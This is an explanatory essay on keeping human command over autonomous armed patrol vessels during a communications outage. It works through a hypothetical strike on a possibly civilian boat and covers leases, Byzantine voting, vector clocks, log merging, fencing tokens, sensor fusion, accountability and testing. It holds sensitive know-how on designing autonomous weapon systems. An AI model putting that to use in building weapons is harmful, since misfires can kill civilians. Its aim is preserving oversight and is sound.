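Software agents that spend money raise the same problem. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a coordinator that is allowed to make two payments and assigns one to each of two AI workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and reassigns its payment to B, which makes that one too. Then A's original request goes through, and the team has made three payments, even though each step looked reasonable to whoever took it.

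Zhu and Wang's remedy is to count any uncertain payment as spent until there is proof that it didn't happen and can't happen later. They also prove that two isolated groups can't both be free to spend a shared unit that nobody has assigned beforehand. The harbour guard faces the same constraint. If A1 goes silent at 10:26, A2 must not take over its remaining engagement, because A1 may still be able to fire. If A1's gun jams partway through an attack, that engagement also counts as used. The evidence for the method comes from proofs, automated checking of a model and deliberate crashes of two database processes, none of which involved a language model.

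### Two groups and one target

Escrow limits how many engagements the force makes but not which craft it targets. A1 and A3 could each stay within their allowance and still fire on the same attack boat. That wastes an engagement, and if the boat is between them, they may hit each other.

The simplest way to keep two vessels from firing on the same spot is to give each its own firing area, separated by a no-fire strip wider than the likely error in the vessels' positions. An attack boat may be able to run along the strip, so the strip needs to lie where a barrier or shallow water already makes an approach difficult.

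The alternative is to assign contacts. Before the split, an operator or the shared plan gives contact 5 to A1 and contact 6 to A3, and each vessel may follow its own contact across the harbour. This works well for boats that everyone could track at 10:00, but it can't cover a boat that appears at 10:10, because two groups that can't communicate can't agree on who takes it. A practical order would assign known boats to individual vessels, divide new ones by area, and forbid any vessel from firing on another's assigned contact in any area.

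Neither method would necessarily have changed what happened to contact 7. A3 logged it as civilian at 10:12, and A1 fired 13 minutes later. At 8 knots a launch covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, enough to leave A3's area and enter A1's. Separate areas prevent two vessels from firing on one craft at the same moment, but they don't provide a way for A3 to warn A1 that a craft is civilian.

### Auctioning the work

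Most of the vessels' tasks are less dangerous than firing, such as inspecting an unidentified boat or watching a wreck. Assigning each small job by majority vote would be slow, so robot teams often hold an auction instead. The consensus-based bundle algorithm is a simple, widely used method for this.

1. Each robot calculates a bid for every task, for example from how far it would have to travel.
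2. It builds an ordered list of tasks (the bundle), adding whichever task suits its route best.
3. It sends its bids to its neighbours, which pass them on, and everyone records the highest bid for each task and the robot that made it.
4. A robot that loses a task drops it, along with every later task on its list, and bids again.

The robot drops the later tasks because it calculated those bids on the assumption that it would already be at the lost one.

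In a partition, each group holds its own auction. A1 may win the inspection of a boat in one group while A3 wins it in the other, so both go. Other tasks may get nobody. If A3 won a task at 09:58 and then broke down, the others' records still show A3 as the winner, and no one else bids. Giving each claim a lease of a few minutes would fix these abandoned tasks but create more duplicates. That tradeoff is worthwhile for inspections, since two views of an unidentified boat are often better than one, but not for firing, so the auction should never assign an engagement.

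Message loss can disrupt coordination even when the network hasn't split completely. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compares six methods for dividing tasks among four simulated robots on a grid, under 24 kinds of impaired communication. When the robots had to allocate ten tasks before moving, two methods reached stable assignments in every condition. In one, called HIPC, each robot predicts its teammates' plans, and in the other, each robot solves the same assignment problem separately. Three other methods, including an asynchronous version of the bundle algorithm, became unreliable as communication got worse.

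Lott and Honary's second study, *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), varied the bundle's length, which is the number of future tasks each robot could claim. With perfect communication, the asynchronous bundle algorithm needed the least total travel when robots could claim up to 12 tasks. When a quarter of the messages were lost, the best limit was two. Keeping the limit at 12 added about 14 per cent to total travel and 30 per cent to the longest single route, probably because long lists leave more outdated claims for other robots to work around. A1 should therefore shorten its list as soon as its links to the other vessels deteriorate, instead of keeping a limit that an engineer chose when communication was good.

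These figures probably overstate how well the robots would perform at sea. In the six-method comparison, the messages that prevented collisions always got through, but a jammer would disrupt those too. The bundle study dropped each message independently, whereas jamming destroys messages in bursts.

In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026), simulated teams of 40 to 100 robots had no collisions at 20 per cent communication loss. Their software predicted the missing information, and a safety filter altered fewer than 8 per cent of the robots' proposed movements. According to *HECTOR* (2026), on robot fleets with human supervisors, robots can correct missed updates if the network reconnects often enough, but they can't collaborate effectively across a lasting split.

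Designers can also make splits less likely. *Failure-Resilient Multi-Robot Coordination with k-Connectivity Constrained Submodular Maximization* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing robots' positions partly so that the survivors stay connected if some fail. If the five vessels form a chain, losing the middle one splits the force, whereas in a ring the other four stay in contact whichever one is lost. But the ring restricts where the vessels can patrol, and a strong jammer can break the links even if no vessel is lost.

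### DARPA's CODE flights

The best-known flight tests of a team working without its commander were part of Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a completed programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Before CODE, an uncrewed aircraft that lost contact with its operators went back to its last programmed mission. CODE aimed to let a team of aircraft adapt their plan together. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones.

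The aircraft began under a human mission commander. When communications deteriorated or failed, they continued without live direction, following the intent of the mission plan. They navigated without GPS, shared information over limited links, divided the objectives among themselves, and searched for and attacked planned targets and ones that appeared during the mission. Simulated air defences protected the targets.

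The final demonstration followed in February 2019. According to DARPA (2019), six RQ-23 Tigershark aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones flew four runs with communications down and GPS unavailable. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the software was meant for. The US Navy's aviation command then took over CODE.

Before the links failed, the mission commander had set the objectives and engineers had written the tactics as "plays" that the team could use. DARPA's *CODE* programme page describes a design in which the aircraft recommend team actions, a supervisor approves or rejects them, and attacks follow established rules of engagement. The supervisor can't review actions during an outage, so the tests that matter most for the harbour are those in which the aircraft attacked newly discovered targets on their own.

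DARPA's announcements do not include success rates for those attacks, the number of wrong targets, or any account of how the aircraft behaved if the team itself split into groups. The flights are good evidence that a connected team can keep working without its commander. They provide much less evidence about whether it attacks only what the commander would have approved, and none about allies with different rules, since one country ran the whole force.

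An earlier round of tests, in 2017, simulated "denied" communications without jamming any radios. Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim (2017) explain in *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* that software on each aircraft intercepted messages and deleted those that a simulated jammer would have blocked. A separate small computer passed on only commands from an approved list. If the aircraft's real control link failed for longer than a set time, a switch disconnected CODE so that the normal recovery procedure could take over. These precautions were sensible on a test range, but they meant that the experimental software controlled an aircraft only while a human crew could still reach it.

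### When a vessel is faulty or captured

Everything so far assumes that a vessel either works correctly or stops. An enemy who boards B1, or a fault that corrupts its software, could make it send false messages, including different ones to different vessels. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors.

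Three votes out of five are no longer enough if an enemy controls B1 and B1 can reach both groups by radio. B1 can then vote for one sector plan with A1 and A2 and for a different one with A3 and B2. Each plan gets three votes, and the two majorities share only the captured vessel.

Requiring four votes solves this. Any two groups of four vessels out of five share at least three members. At most one of those is the captured vessel, so at least two working vessels belong to both groups, and they will not support conflicting plans. The force can't require all five votes, because the captured vessel could block every decision by staying silent.

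Tolerating *f* such faults takes at least 3*f* + 1 members. A group of *n* members can't wait for more than *n* − *f* of them before deciding, since *f* may never answer. Any two sets of that size have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common, and this number must be greater than *f* so that the overlap includes a working member. That gives *n* > 3*f*. Four, five or six vessels can therefore tolerate only one Byzantine fault, and tolerating two takes seven. Digital signatures can lower the requirement if messages always arrive within a known time, but jamming removes that guarantee.

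Five vessels can tolerate one captured member only while at least four can communicate. After the split at 10:00, {A1, A2, B1} has enough votes to tolerate crashes but not a capture. The commander must decide in advance whether the voting rule should protect against capture or only against crashes. Three votes are probably enough to redraw patrol sectors, since a bad plan would leave a gap in the patrol but would not cause a weapon to be fired. If the commander requires four, the sectors can't be changed until contact returns.

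The bound also applies to the total number of faults, whatever their causes. If nation A's three vessels share a software flaw, the force has three faults at once, more than it can tolerate. Using different software on nation B's vessels doesn't solve this, because B1 and B2 can't outvote the other three.

Auctions and escrow need protection too. A captured B1 could win every task by claiming to be closest and then do none of them, so the other vessels should compare its bids with its radar position and reopen tasks it doesn't start. Zhu and Wang's proofs for escrow assume that the part of the system enforcing the budget is trustworthy, but an enemy who takes over A1's firing controller could ignore the limit of two engagements. The surest safeguard is to send A1 out with only enough ammunition for two.

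## Reconciling records, plans and orders after contact returns

When the jamming ends at 10:40, the command post has a revocation that no vessel received, A1 has a record of an engagement that nobody ashore knows about, and A3 has logged the target as civilian. Suppose also that A1, A2 and B1 redrew their patrol sectors at 10:15. Copying these records to everyone takes seconds once the link works, but combining them is harder because observations, plans, orders and completed acts each need a different method.

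| What diverged | In the harbour | How to reconcile it |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A3 logged contact 7 as civilian, and A1 classified it as an attack boat | Keep every report with its source, and count each measurement once |
| Plans | One group redrew the sectors, and the other kept the old ones | Choose one plan for everybody |
| Orders | The shore revoked the authority to engage, and the vessels had only the earlier permission | Apply the newest valid order from someone entitled to give it |
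| Acts | A1 fired at 10:25 | Record it, count it and deal with the consequences |

A commander can discard an outdated plan because it concerns only the future, but discarding an outdated sighting destroys evidence. Voting can settle which sectors to patrol, but it can't establish whether people were aboard contact 7. A new order takes effect when it arrives and doesn't change what A1 did before then.

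### From first contact to normal command

The vessels and the shore should return to normal command in a fixed order.

1. *Authenticate.* The shore and each vessel check each other's digital signatures. A vessel that fails the check, or whose sensors recorded someone opening its hull, stays out of the exchange until a person inspects it.
2. *Suspend the authority to use force.* The vessels go on steering, watching and obstructing, but fire only if an officer approves the particular target.
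3. *Exchange logs.* Engagements, people in danger, revocations and civilian labels go first, as short messages. Images and full logs follow.
4. *Merge the observations.* Software combines the reports and lists the contradictions that it can't settle.
5. *Bring conflicts to people in order of urgency.* Possible survivors come first, then any craft that a vessel might attack by mistake, then gaps in the patrol.
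6. *Issue new numbered orders.* These replace all the earlier ones, including those that haven't changed, so that nobody has to work out which old orders still apply.
7. *Resume.* An officer renews a vessel's lease only after the vessel has acknowledged its new orders.

The suspension comes before the exchange of logs because a half-finished exchange is dangerous. At 10:41, for example, A1 might have received a new permission to fire but not A3's civilian label.

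After 40 minutes of jamming, no leases are left to suspend, since they all expired at 10:30. A shorter outage is harder to handle. Suppose the jamming stops after 15 minutes, when three attack boats are two nautical miles from the quay. At 30 knots they will arrive in four minutes, and exchanging logs may take three of those minutes.

The commander's best choice is usually to let officers approve individual targets over the restored link. Nation B's operators are back in contact too, so B1 and B2 may be able to fire for the first time since 10:00. But an officer who has seen nothing for 15 minutes may approve whatever A1's software recommends. If there are too many boats for the officers to judge one by one, the commander can shorten the suspension instead. The vessels would apply the revocations and civilian labels, which are a few hundred bytes, and then fire within what remains of their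 leases while the other records transfer. The third choice is to hold fire, obstruct the boats and accept that one may get through.

An enemy could try to exploit the suspension by briefly lifting the jamming and then resuming it. A1's orders should therefore cover what it does if the link fails again during the exchange. It should apply any restrictions that have arrived and return to its lease, keeping the original end time. This gives A1 no new permissions and prevents the enemy from disarming it by pausing the jamming for a few seconds.

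### Which events could have influenced which

To decide whether A1 disobeyed the revocation, investigators have to establish what information could have reached it by 10:25. Clock times alone aren't enough to establish this. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) uses three rules to define a more useful relation between events, "happened before".

- If two events occur in the same computer, the earlier one happened before the later one.
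- Sending a message happened before receiving it.
- If *a* happened before *b*, and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

Two events are concurrent if neither could have affected the other, even if they happened at different times. The shore's revocation at 10:20 and A1's engagement at 10:25 were concurrent because no message connected them.

Software can detect this with a vector clock, a list with one counter for each recorder. Each recorder adds one to its own counter whenever it logs an event, and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. The receiving recorder compares that list with its own and keeps the higher number in each position. Its list therefore shows how much of the other recorders' history has reached it. The table below leaves out A2, B1 and B2, starts every counter at zero at 10:00 and counts only three events.

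| Event | Shore | A1 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12: A3 logs contact 7 as civilian | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10:20: the shore revokes the authority to engage | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:25: A1 engages contact 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One event happened before another if none of its numbers is higher and at least one is lower. The revocation has the higher number in the shore's column and the engagement has the higher number in A1's, so the two are concurrent. By the same test, A3's log entry was concurrent with both. Real logs would contain thousands of entries, but A1's counter for the shore would still be zero.

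Now suppose the revocation had reached A1 at 10:22. A1 would have logged its arrival as (1, 1, 0) and the engagement as (1, 2, 0). The revocation, at (1, 0, 0), would then have happened before the engagement, and investigators would look for a fault that made A1 fire against an order it had received. The clock times of the revocation and the engagement are the same in both cases.

Lamport's own clocks are simpler, with a single counter in each computer. A computer that receives a message moves its counter past the number the message carries. If one event happened before another, it has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that it happened first. The method puts all events in one sequence by sorting them by number and breaking ties with an arbitrary ranking of the computers. In the harbour, each of the three events would have the number 1, so the ranking alone would determine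 whether the revocation appears before or after the engagement. Lamport calls the resulting sequence "somewhat arbitrary". It is good enough for deciding which computer uses a printer next, but an inquiry into a death can't rely on it to establish which event happened first.

Vector clocks also miss anything that happens outside the system. Lamport's example is a person who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The computers may put the second request first because they have no record of the call. If staff fired a red flare at 10:21 to mean "hold fire", and A1's camera recorded it, the vectors would still show the revocation and the engagement as concurrent. Investigators therefore need to ask the staff about every signal they tried, including any the software didn't record.

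Ordinary clocks are still useful for showing how long the rescue craft had been at sea and how old A1's permission was. The vessels' own timers are easily accurate enough to distinguish 10:20 from 10:25.

### Why the latest timestamp should not win

Many databases settle conflicts by keeping whichever entry has the latest timestamp. The rule is easy to program and gives everyone the same answer. But it loses concurrent updates, according to Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011) in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*.

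In the harbour, A3 labelled contact 7 "civilian" at 10:12, and A1 recorded "attack boat" when it fired at 10:25. A database that keeps only the latest label would store "attack boat" and delete the only sign that A1 might have hit a civilian craft, even if nobody intended to hide it.

Sorting the orders by time is also misleading. The sequence would read "10:20, authority revoked; 10:25, A1 fires". Both times would be correct, but a reader would assume that A1 had received the order and disobeyed it. The combined log should therefore show when each order was issued and when each vessel received it. For the revocation, A1's time of receipt would be some time after 10:40.

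### Records that merge in any order

Some records, which Shapiro and colleagues call conflict-free replicated data types, can merge without anyone choosing between versions. Each copy accepts changes without contacting the others, as a vessel must during a partition if it gives up consistency to keep working. When contact returns, a merge rule combines the copies. The rule must give the same result regardless of the order in which copies merge, how they are grouped, or whether one arrives twice. Copies that have received the same changes then always match.

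The simplest example is a set that only grows. If A1's log has 400 entries and A3's has 350, the merged log contains every entry from both, with shared entries listed once. This method works well for logs of sightings and messages.

Engagements should be counted separately for each vessel. Merging the records then means taking the higher figure for each vessel and adding those figures together. Comparing only the group totals can give the wrong answer. If A1 and A3 had each fired once, each group would have a total of one, and keeping the higher total would give one instead of two. Adding the totals would correct that case, but if only A1 had fired and both A1 and B1 reported it, the sum would be two instead of one. In the actual case, counting by vessel gives one engagement, which leaves five for the commander to divide again.

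When entries can be removed from a list as well as added, its designers must decide which change is safer to keep if the two conflict. Suppose one group adds a craft to the no-fire list while the other removes it. Shapiro and colleagues point out that the groups' copies would end up matching whether the rule favored the addition, the removal, or the copy with the highest network address. The addition should win on a no-fire list and the removal on a list of permitted targets, so using the same rule for both would make one of them dangerous.

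Merging can also produce a result that no single sequence of the same changes would have produced. Suppose one group adds contact 5 to the no-fire list and then removes contact 6, while the other adds contact 6 and then removes contact 5. If the merge rule favors additions over conflicting removals, both contacts stay on the list. If the same four changes had been made one after another in a single place, the last would have been a removal, so at least one contact would be missing. On a no-fire list, the extra entry only prevents the guard from firing on a contact it could otherwise have targeted.

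These guarantees assume that copies may crash but never send false data, so authentication has to come before merging. If an enemy has captured B1 and invents 50 sightings, a correct merge will deliver all 50 to every vessel. A signature shows which vessel contributed an entry, so the staff can set all of B1's entries aside later, but only if the merge has kept the sources.

Merge software may contain mistakes even without enemy interference. Gomes, Kleppmann and colleagues (2017) note in *Verifying Strong Eventual Consistency in Distributed Systems* that many published algorithms for keeping copies consistent later turned out to be wrong, including some with supposed computer-checked proofs. They built a framework for checking such proofs properly. An allied force should require a proof of this kind for its merge code and keep the original logs so that engineers can repeat a faulty merge.

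The copies can match and still be wrong. If A3's camera system misclassified an attack boat as a launch, all five vessels and the shore will end up with the same error. Staff may even trust the error more because every screen shows it.

### Repairing plans and making amends

Reconciling plans usually means choosing between them. A1, A2 and B1 formed a majority when they agreed on sectors at 10:15, so A3 and B2 can adopt those sectors when they reconnect, unless the command post prefers something else. Smaller arrangements may clash, for example if A2 and A3 each reserved the only refuelling berth for 11:00.

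Bayou, a storage system that Xerox researchers built in the 1990s for laptops that were often offline, dealt with nearly the same problem. In its meeting-room application, each booking included a test, such as whether the room was free at 1:30, and a list of acceptable alternatives. When two copies of the calendar synced, Bayou put the bookings in a common order, undid those that were out of place and ran them again. If a booking now failed its test, Bayou tried the alternatives, and if none worked, it recorded the conflict in an error log for a person to resolve. Every booking remained tentative until one designated computer confirmed it.

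For the harbour guard, the command post would be that computer. A3's reservation could include the test "is the berth free at 11:00?" and the alternative "11:30". Whoever writes the reservation chooses the alternatives, which works better than a general rule because only they know whether A3 has enough fuel to wait.

Software can safely undo and rerun entries to recalculate reservations and other plans, but it must never do this to the record of what happened. If it inserted the 10:20 revocation into A1's history and reran the log, A1 would have no permission to fire at 10:25, and the corrected log would contain no engagement even though a boat had sunk.

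When an act has already affected other people, the most anyone can do is offset it with a new action. Database engineers call this a compensating transaction. A shop that has charged a customer twice issues a refund, and both the second charge and the refund stay in the accounts. If A2 turned back a ferry at 10:30 to keep the channel clear, the command post can escort the ferry in and apologise to the operator, but the passengers are still late.

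Nothing offsets a completed strike in that sense. The force can rescue survivors, treat the wounded, tell families the truth and pay for the boat. These actions matter, but they don't restore things to how they were at 10:24. Designers can't rely on reconciliation to repair an engagement, so the protection has to come from the limits that applied before A1 fired.

### Keeping late orders from taking effect

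A restored network may deliver old messages. Suppose B2 stored a copy of the morning's permission to fire and forwards it to A1 at 10:42, a minute after A1 received the revocation. If A1 followed whichever order arrived last, it would treat the permission as valid again.

*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a remedy called a fencing token, a number that goes up each time a service grants a program permission to change a shared file. In the paper's example, the first program gets number 33 and then pauses for so long that its permission expires. A second program gets number 34 and changes the file. When the first program resumes and tries to write, the storage server rejects the write because it has already processed number 34.

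In the harbour, the permission could be order 33 and the revocation order 34. A1's firing controller stores the highest number it has accepted, so if it has already accepted order 34, it ignores order 33 when that arrives at 10:42. The numbers catch out-of-date orders that the check against replayed messages could miss. A1 may never have received this copy of the permission before, and its signature is genuine.

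Kleppmann stresses that the receiver has to do the checking, because a program may pause between confirming that its permission is still valid and acting on it. He cites a network incident in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late. A1's targeting software could confirm at 10:29:58 that the lease was valid, stall for five seconds, and send the fire command at 10:30:03. The firing controller therefore has to check both the order number and the lease at the instant it closes the circuit, because nothing after it can reject a shot the way a storage server can reject a late change.

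Fencing tokens would not have saved contact 7, because the highest token number that had reached A1 by 10:25 was 33. A token stops an old order only after a newer one has arrived, so during an outage the system still depends on the lease to do this.

The numbers also have to come from one place. If a backup command post takes over during an outage and both posts issue an order 35, the vessels can't tell which is newer. Kleppmann thinks generating reliable tokens probably requires a consensus method. A harbour command could use two-part numbers whose first part increases whenever command passes to another post. Order 2-1 from the backup would outrank order 1-35 from the original. If the original post is still working, it would have to stop issuing orders once it learns of the change.

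### Counting one report twice

A less obvious hazard in merging positions is that one measurement can be counted twice. Suppose A3 measured the position of an anchored barge at 09:59 and sent the result to A1. At 10:40 both vessels report where the barge is. Each estimate has a variance (average squared error) of 100 square metres, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 metres. Both estimates come from A3's one measurement, although they look like two sources.

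The standard way to combine independent estimates is to add the inverses of their variances:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂ = 1/100 + 1/100, so P = 50

The software now reports a typical error of about 7 metres, although nobody has learned anything new about the barge. If the vessels exchange the combined figure and combine it again, the reported error falls to 5 metres. After five rounds, A1 would report the barge's position to within 2 metres, based on a single measurement accurate to 10 metres. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call this problem "data incest" in *Decentralized Data Fusion*.

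If A1 treats position estimates as more precise than they are, it could fire past the barge without a safe margin, or wrongly rule out that a launch seen 8 metres from a tracked attack boat is the same craft.

Covariance intersection avoids the mistake. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, credit the method to a 1997 paper by Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann. It gives the two estimates weights that add up to one:

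1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂]

Here x₁ and x₂ are the estimated positions, P₁ and P₂ are their variances, and ω is a number between 0 and 1 that the software chooses to make the result as precise as possible. For the barge, 1/P is ω/100 + (1 − ω)/100 = 1/100, so the variance stays at 100 whatever the value of ω. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, works through the same case with variances of 1. The ordinary method gives a combined variance of 0.5, and covariance intersection gives 1.

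Covariance intersection keeps the better of two estimates of a single number, such as distance along a channel, but it can combine two estimates of a position on a map. Suppose A1's estimate of a boat's position has a variance of 100 from north to south and 400 from east to west, and A3's has these variances swapped. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 160 in both directions, which is better overall than either vessel's estimate. Treating the two estimates as independent would give 80.

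If the two estimates are independent, 80 is correct and the cautious figure wastes information. *State Estimation* (2026) criticizes the method because it can't use independent information even when the data contain it. But Reinhardt and colleagues proved that when nothing is known about how two estimates are related, no method of combining them can guarantee a smaller error. The proof doesn't extend to three or more estimates, and their counterexample suggests that a tighter method may exist. A force of five vessels may therefore be more cautious than it needs to be.

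Ahmed and Frémont (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario*, used covariance intersection in a simulation where three drones and a surface vessel tracked floating containers. The median error was between 2.2 and 4.7 metres, depending on the container. They write that robots' estimates may overlap because the robots start from the same information, observe the same things, assume the same kind of movement or pass on one another's reports. A copied report is therefore only one way A1 and A3 could share an error.

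It is better to exchange the original measurements when possible. If every measurement has a unique name, the merged log contains A3's 09:59 reading only once, and the software can recalculate the barge's position from the beginning. But vessels usually send compact summaries to save bandwidth, and allies may refuse to share raw sensor data. Forsling and colleagues say that keeping track of shared information can be impossible. A sensible design uses named measurements where it has them and covariance intersection for everything else.

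Labels can also be counted twice, and no formula corrects for it. If A1 classified contact 7 as an attack boat and sent the label to A2 and B1, all three logs will contain it. An officer who sees that three vessels agree and only A3 differs may conclude that A3 was wrong. Each label therefore needs to show whether the vessel based it on its own sensors or copied it from another vessel.

### What to do about contact 7

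A1's first message after the jamming should report that A1 engaged a craft at 10:25, where it did so, and what its sensors have detected there since. A3's civilian label should arrive within seconds. The software should sound an alarm when it finds that the two labels contradict each other, and leave both in place.

If there is a reasonable chance that people are in the water, the staff should start the search before working out which label is right. The Second Geneva Convention requires the parties to search for the shipwrecked after each engagement, without delay. A2 and B1 could have begun searching at 10:25, and by 10:40 they have lost 15 minutes. Their standing orders should therefore require them to search after any engagement, whether or not they can reach the shore.

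The quickest check is to call the rescue craft on marine radio, which the jamming may also have blocked until now. If its crew answers from somewhere else, contact 7 was not the rescue craft, though it may have been another civilian boat. If nobody answers, the staff should assume that contact 7 was the rescue craft.

They also have to make sure that both log entries describe the same craft, since two groups that can't communicate may give the number 7 to different boats. Comparing the positions, speeds and images from 10:12 and 10:25 should help. The staff should assume the entries describe one boat until someone has ruled that out, because mistaking one boat for two could leave people in the sea.

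The combined record should state that A3 logged contact 7 as civilian at 10:12, that A1 classified it as an attack boat at 10:25, and that the conflict is unresolved. It should keep the images, confidence score and software version behind each label. If investigators later reach a conclusion, they should add it as a third entry under their own names. Either label could be wrong. For example, if an enemy had disguised an attack boat as a launch, A3's label would be false even though it matched what its camera recorded.

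Nation A should not renew the leases of A2 and A3 in the meantime if they use the same recognition software as A1, since they would share any flaw in it. Suspending all three leaves the harbour defended only by obstruction and whatever B1 and B2 can do under nation B's operators, a serious loss of protection if contact 7 was hostile after all. A compromise is to let A2 and A3 fire only at targets that an officer has examined on live video.

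To preserve the evidence, every vessel should stop overwriting old data as soon as contact returns, and the merge should work on copies. Each log entry can also include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that tampering is visible. Anyone who alters the 10:25 entry then has to recalculate every later code to hide the change, and the new codes won't match the copies that A2 and B1 received at the time.

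Even an intact log may record that A1's software gave contact 7 a 94 per cent chance of being an attack boat without recording why. Investigators who have the original images and the exact software version can rerun the classification, changing one detail at a time to find out which ones mattered. They can't do this if an engineer updates A1 that afternoon without saving the old version.

### Who answers for the engagement

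The vectors indicate that the shore had withdrawn A1's permission to fire, but no information on board could have shown this. The officer was right to revoke the permission, and the vessel followed the orders it had. If contact 7 was the rescue craft, the inquiry could find that everyone acted reasonably and hold nobody responsible for the deaths.

The lease makes that outcome harder to defend. A named commander signed a permission that would last for 30 minutes without contact. It had a time limit mainly because those ashore might change their minds during that time and be unable to tell A1. The engagement at 10:25 was therefore a foreseeable result of the commander's decision, and the commander should have to explain it. Having to explain it doesn't imply guilt, since a careful commander might have a complete answer.

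Other people may have more to explain, depending on what the logs contain.

| Finding | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|
| The revocation reached A1 before it fired | The people who designed, tested and approved the firing controller |
| The revocation did not arrive, and the lease was valid | The commander who signed the lease, and the officials who approved its length |
| The shore knew before 10:00 that a rescue craft would put out | The staff who renewed the permission without mentioning it |
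| The staff revoked the permission but let the rescue craft sail towards A1 | The duty officers, who should have treated A1 as armed until 10:30 |
| A1's software misread a craft that a trained person would have recognised | The developers, and whoever accepted the test results |

More than one of these findings could be true. An inquiry that looks for one person to blame will probably choose the most junior person who operated a console, such as the duty officer whose message never arrived.

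Nation A is responsible as a state whatever the inquiry decides about individuals, because A1 is its vessel and was acting on its orders. Nation A can compensate the victims without waiting for a finding of personal fault. The log of messages between A1 and B1 should show whether B1 helped to aim the weapon. If it did, nation B may share responsibility.

Some people would object that no commander can fairly answer for a decision that software made 25 minutes after the last contact. A commander who agrees should say so before signing, and can ask for a shorter lease, better evidence that the software recognises rescue craft, or an order that keeps civilian boats in port during an alarm. A government that wants someone to answer for A1 must also let that person refuse to send it out.

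## Testing whether human control survives an outage

The commander who signs A1's lease relies on claims that someone can check before the vessel sails. "Under human control" is too vague to check, because a vessel that obeys every order in normal conditions may mishandle one that arrives late, twice or in the wrong sequence. Testers need quantities they can measure while the link is down.

### What to measure

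The pass marks in this table are illustrative, and a real commander would have to choose and defend them.

| Measure | How to test it | Pass mark for the harbour guard |
|---|---|---|
| Acts outside retained authority | Compare every logged action with the permissions the vessel held at that instant | None |
| Time from sending a recall to obeying it | Start timing when the officer sends it and stop when the firing circuit opens | Five seconds on a working link |
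| Longest use of a revoked permission | Cut the link just after a renewal, then revoke | 30 minutes, plus clock error and the time to finish an attack |
| Share of conflicts that reach a person | Plant known contradictions in the logs before contact returns | Every conflict about people or the use of force |
| Time for an officer to regain an accurate picture | Blank the screen at intervals and ask which vessels may fire and what each is doing | Three minutes |

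Staff revoked the permission at 10:20, but it stayed usable for ten more minutes. If they had revoked it just after 10:00, it would have stayed usable for almost the full 30 minutes. Ordinary clock drift adds only about 0.04 seconds, but a faulty timer could keep the vessel armed for much longer, so testers should deliberately slow A1's timer.

Testers should report the longest recall time as well as the average. If 99 recalls take two seconds each and one takes 20 minutes, the average is only about 14 seconds.

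A system can also cause a disaster without exceeding its authority. A1 held a valid lease at 10:25, so it would score zero violations even if contact 7 was the rescue craft. Testers should separately count engagements that the commander would have stopped with the information available ashore. They should treat a contradiction as having reached a person only when an officer can describe it, because software could report the conflict over contact 7 as the 400th alert on a list, where an officer may not notice it.

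### Breaking the links on purpose

Engineers can reproduce most outages in the lab. They run the software for all five vessels and the command post, and route every message through a program that can drop, delay, copy or reorder it. DARPA's CODE flights simulated jamming in a similar way.

Jepsen, a project the engineer Kyle Kingsbury started in 2013, tests databases by splitting the network while several programs send changes. A checker then compares what the database kept with what it had confirmed. In an early test, Redis, a widely used database, lost 1,126 of 1,998 confirmed entries after a split.

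For the harbour guard, testers could cut the link in one direction, deliver order 33 after order 34, or freeze A1's targeting software for five seconds just before its lease expires. The two nations have to test their software together, because if each tests only its own vessels, nobody will find out what happens when B2 forwards an old permission to A1.

Random faults may never produce the one sequence that causes harm, so engineers also use model checking. They describe the vessels' modes, messages and timers in a precise notation and state a rule, such as "the firing circuit never closes after the lease expires". A program then checks every sequence of events that the description allows. If any sequence breaks the rule, the program lists the steps that led to the violation.

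*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes a flaw in an Amazon database that could have lost customers' data. Model checking found it after design reviews, code reviews and ordinary testing had missed it. The shortest sequence of steps that triggered the flaw was 35 steps long.

The number of cases to check grows quickly. Five vessels with four modes each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Each of nation A's three vessels may have used zero, one or two engagements, which multiplies the total by 27. Each may also be anywhere from 0 to 30 whole minutes into its lease, which multiplies it by 31³, giving about 824 million. Messages in transit multiply it again, so engineers often check a smaller version with two or three vessels and a shorter lease. If the smaller version passes, that is good evidence, but not proof, that the full force would pass too.

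Model checking also covers only the design. It can't show whether programmers have implemented the design correctly or whether A1's camera will recognise a launch with a closed cabin. Simulation can vary the traffic, weather and jamming over thousands of runs, but only in ways its builders thought of. Live trials with real jammers are the main way to discover problems such as interference between radios, a wet antenna or a ferry that blocks the signal.

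These trials belong on a closed range with the weapons disabled, because jamming communications in a working port would also disrupt the ferries. A safety boat needs an independent way to stop each vessel, and the software under test must not be able to use it as a link to its commander. Before each trial, engineers should write down what the simulation predicts. If the prediction is wrong, they have reason to distrust the thousands of simulated runs, even if the vessel behaved safely during the trial.

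### How much 300 clean trials can establish

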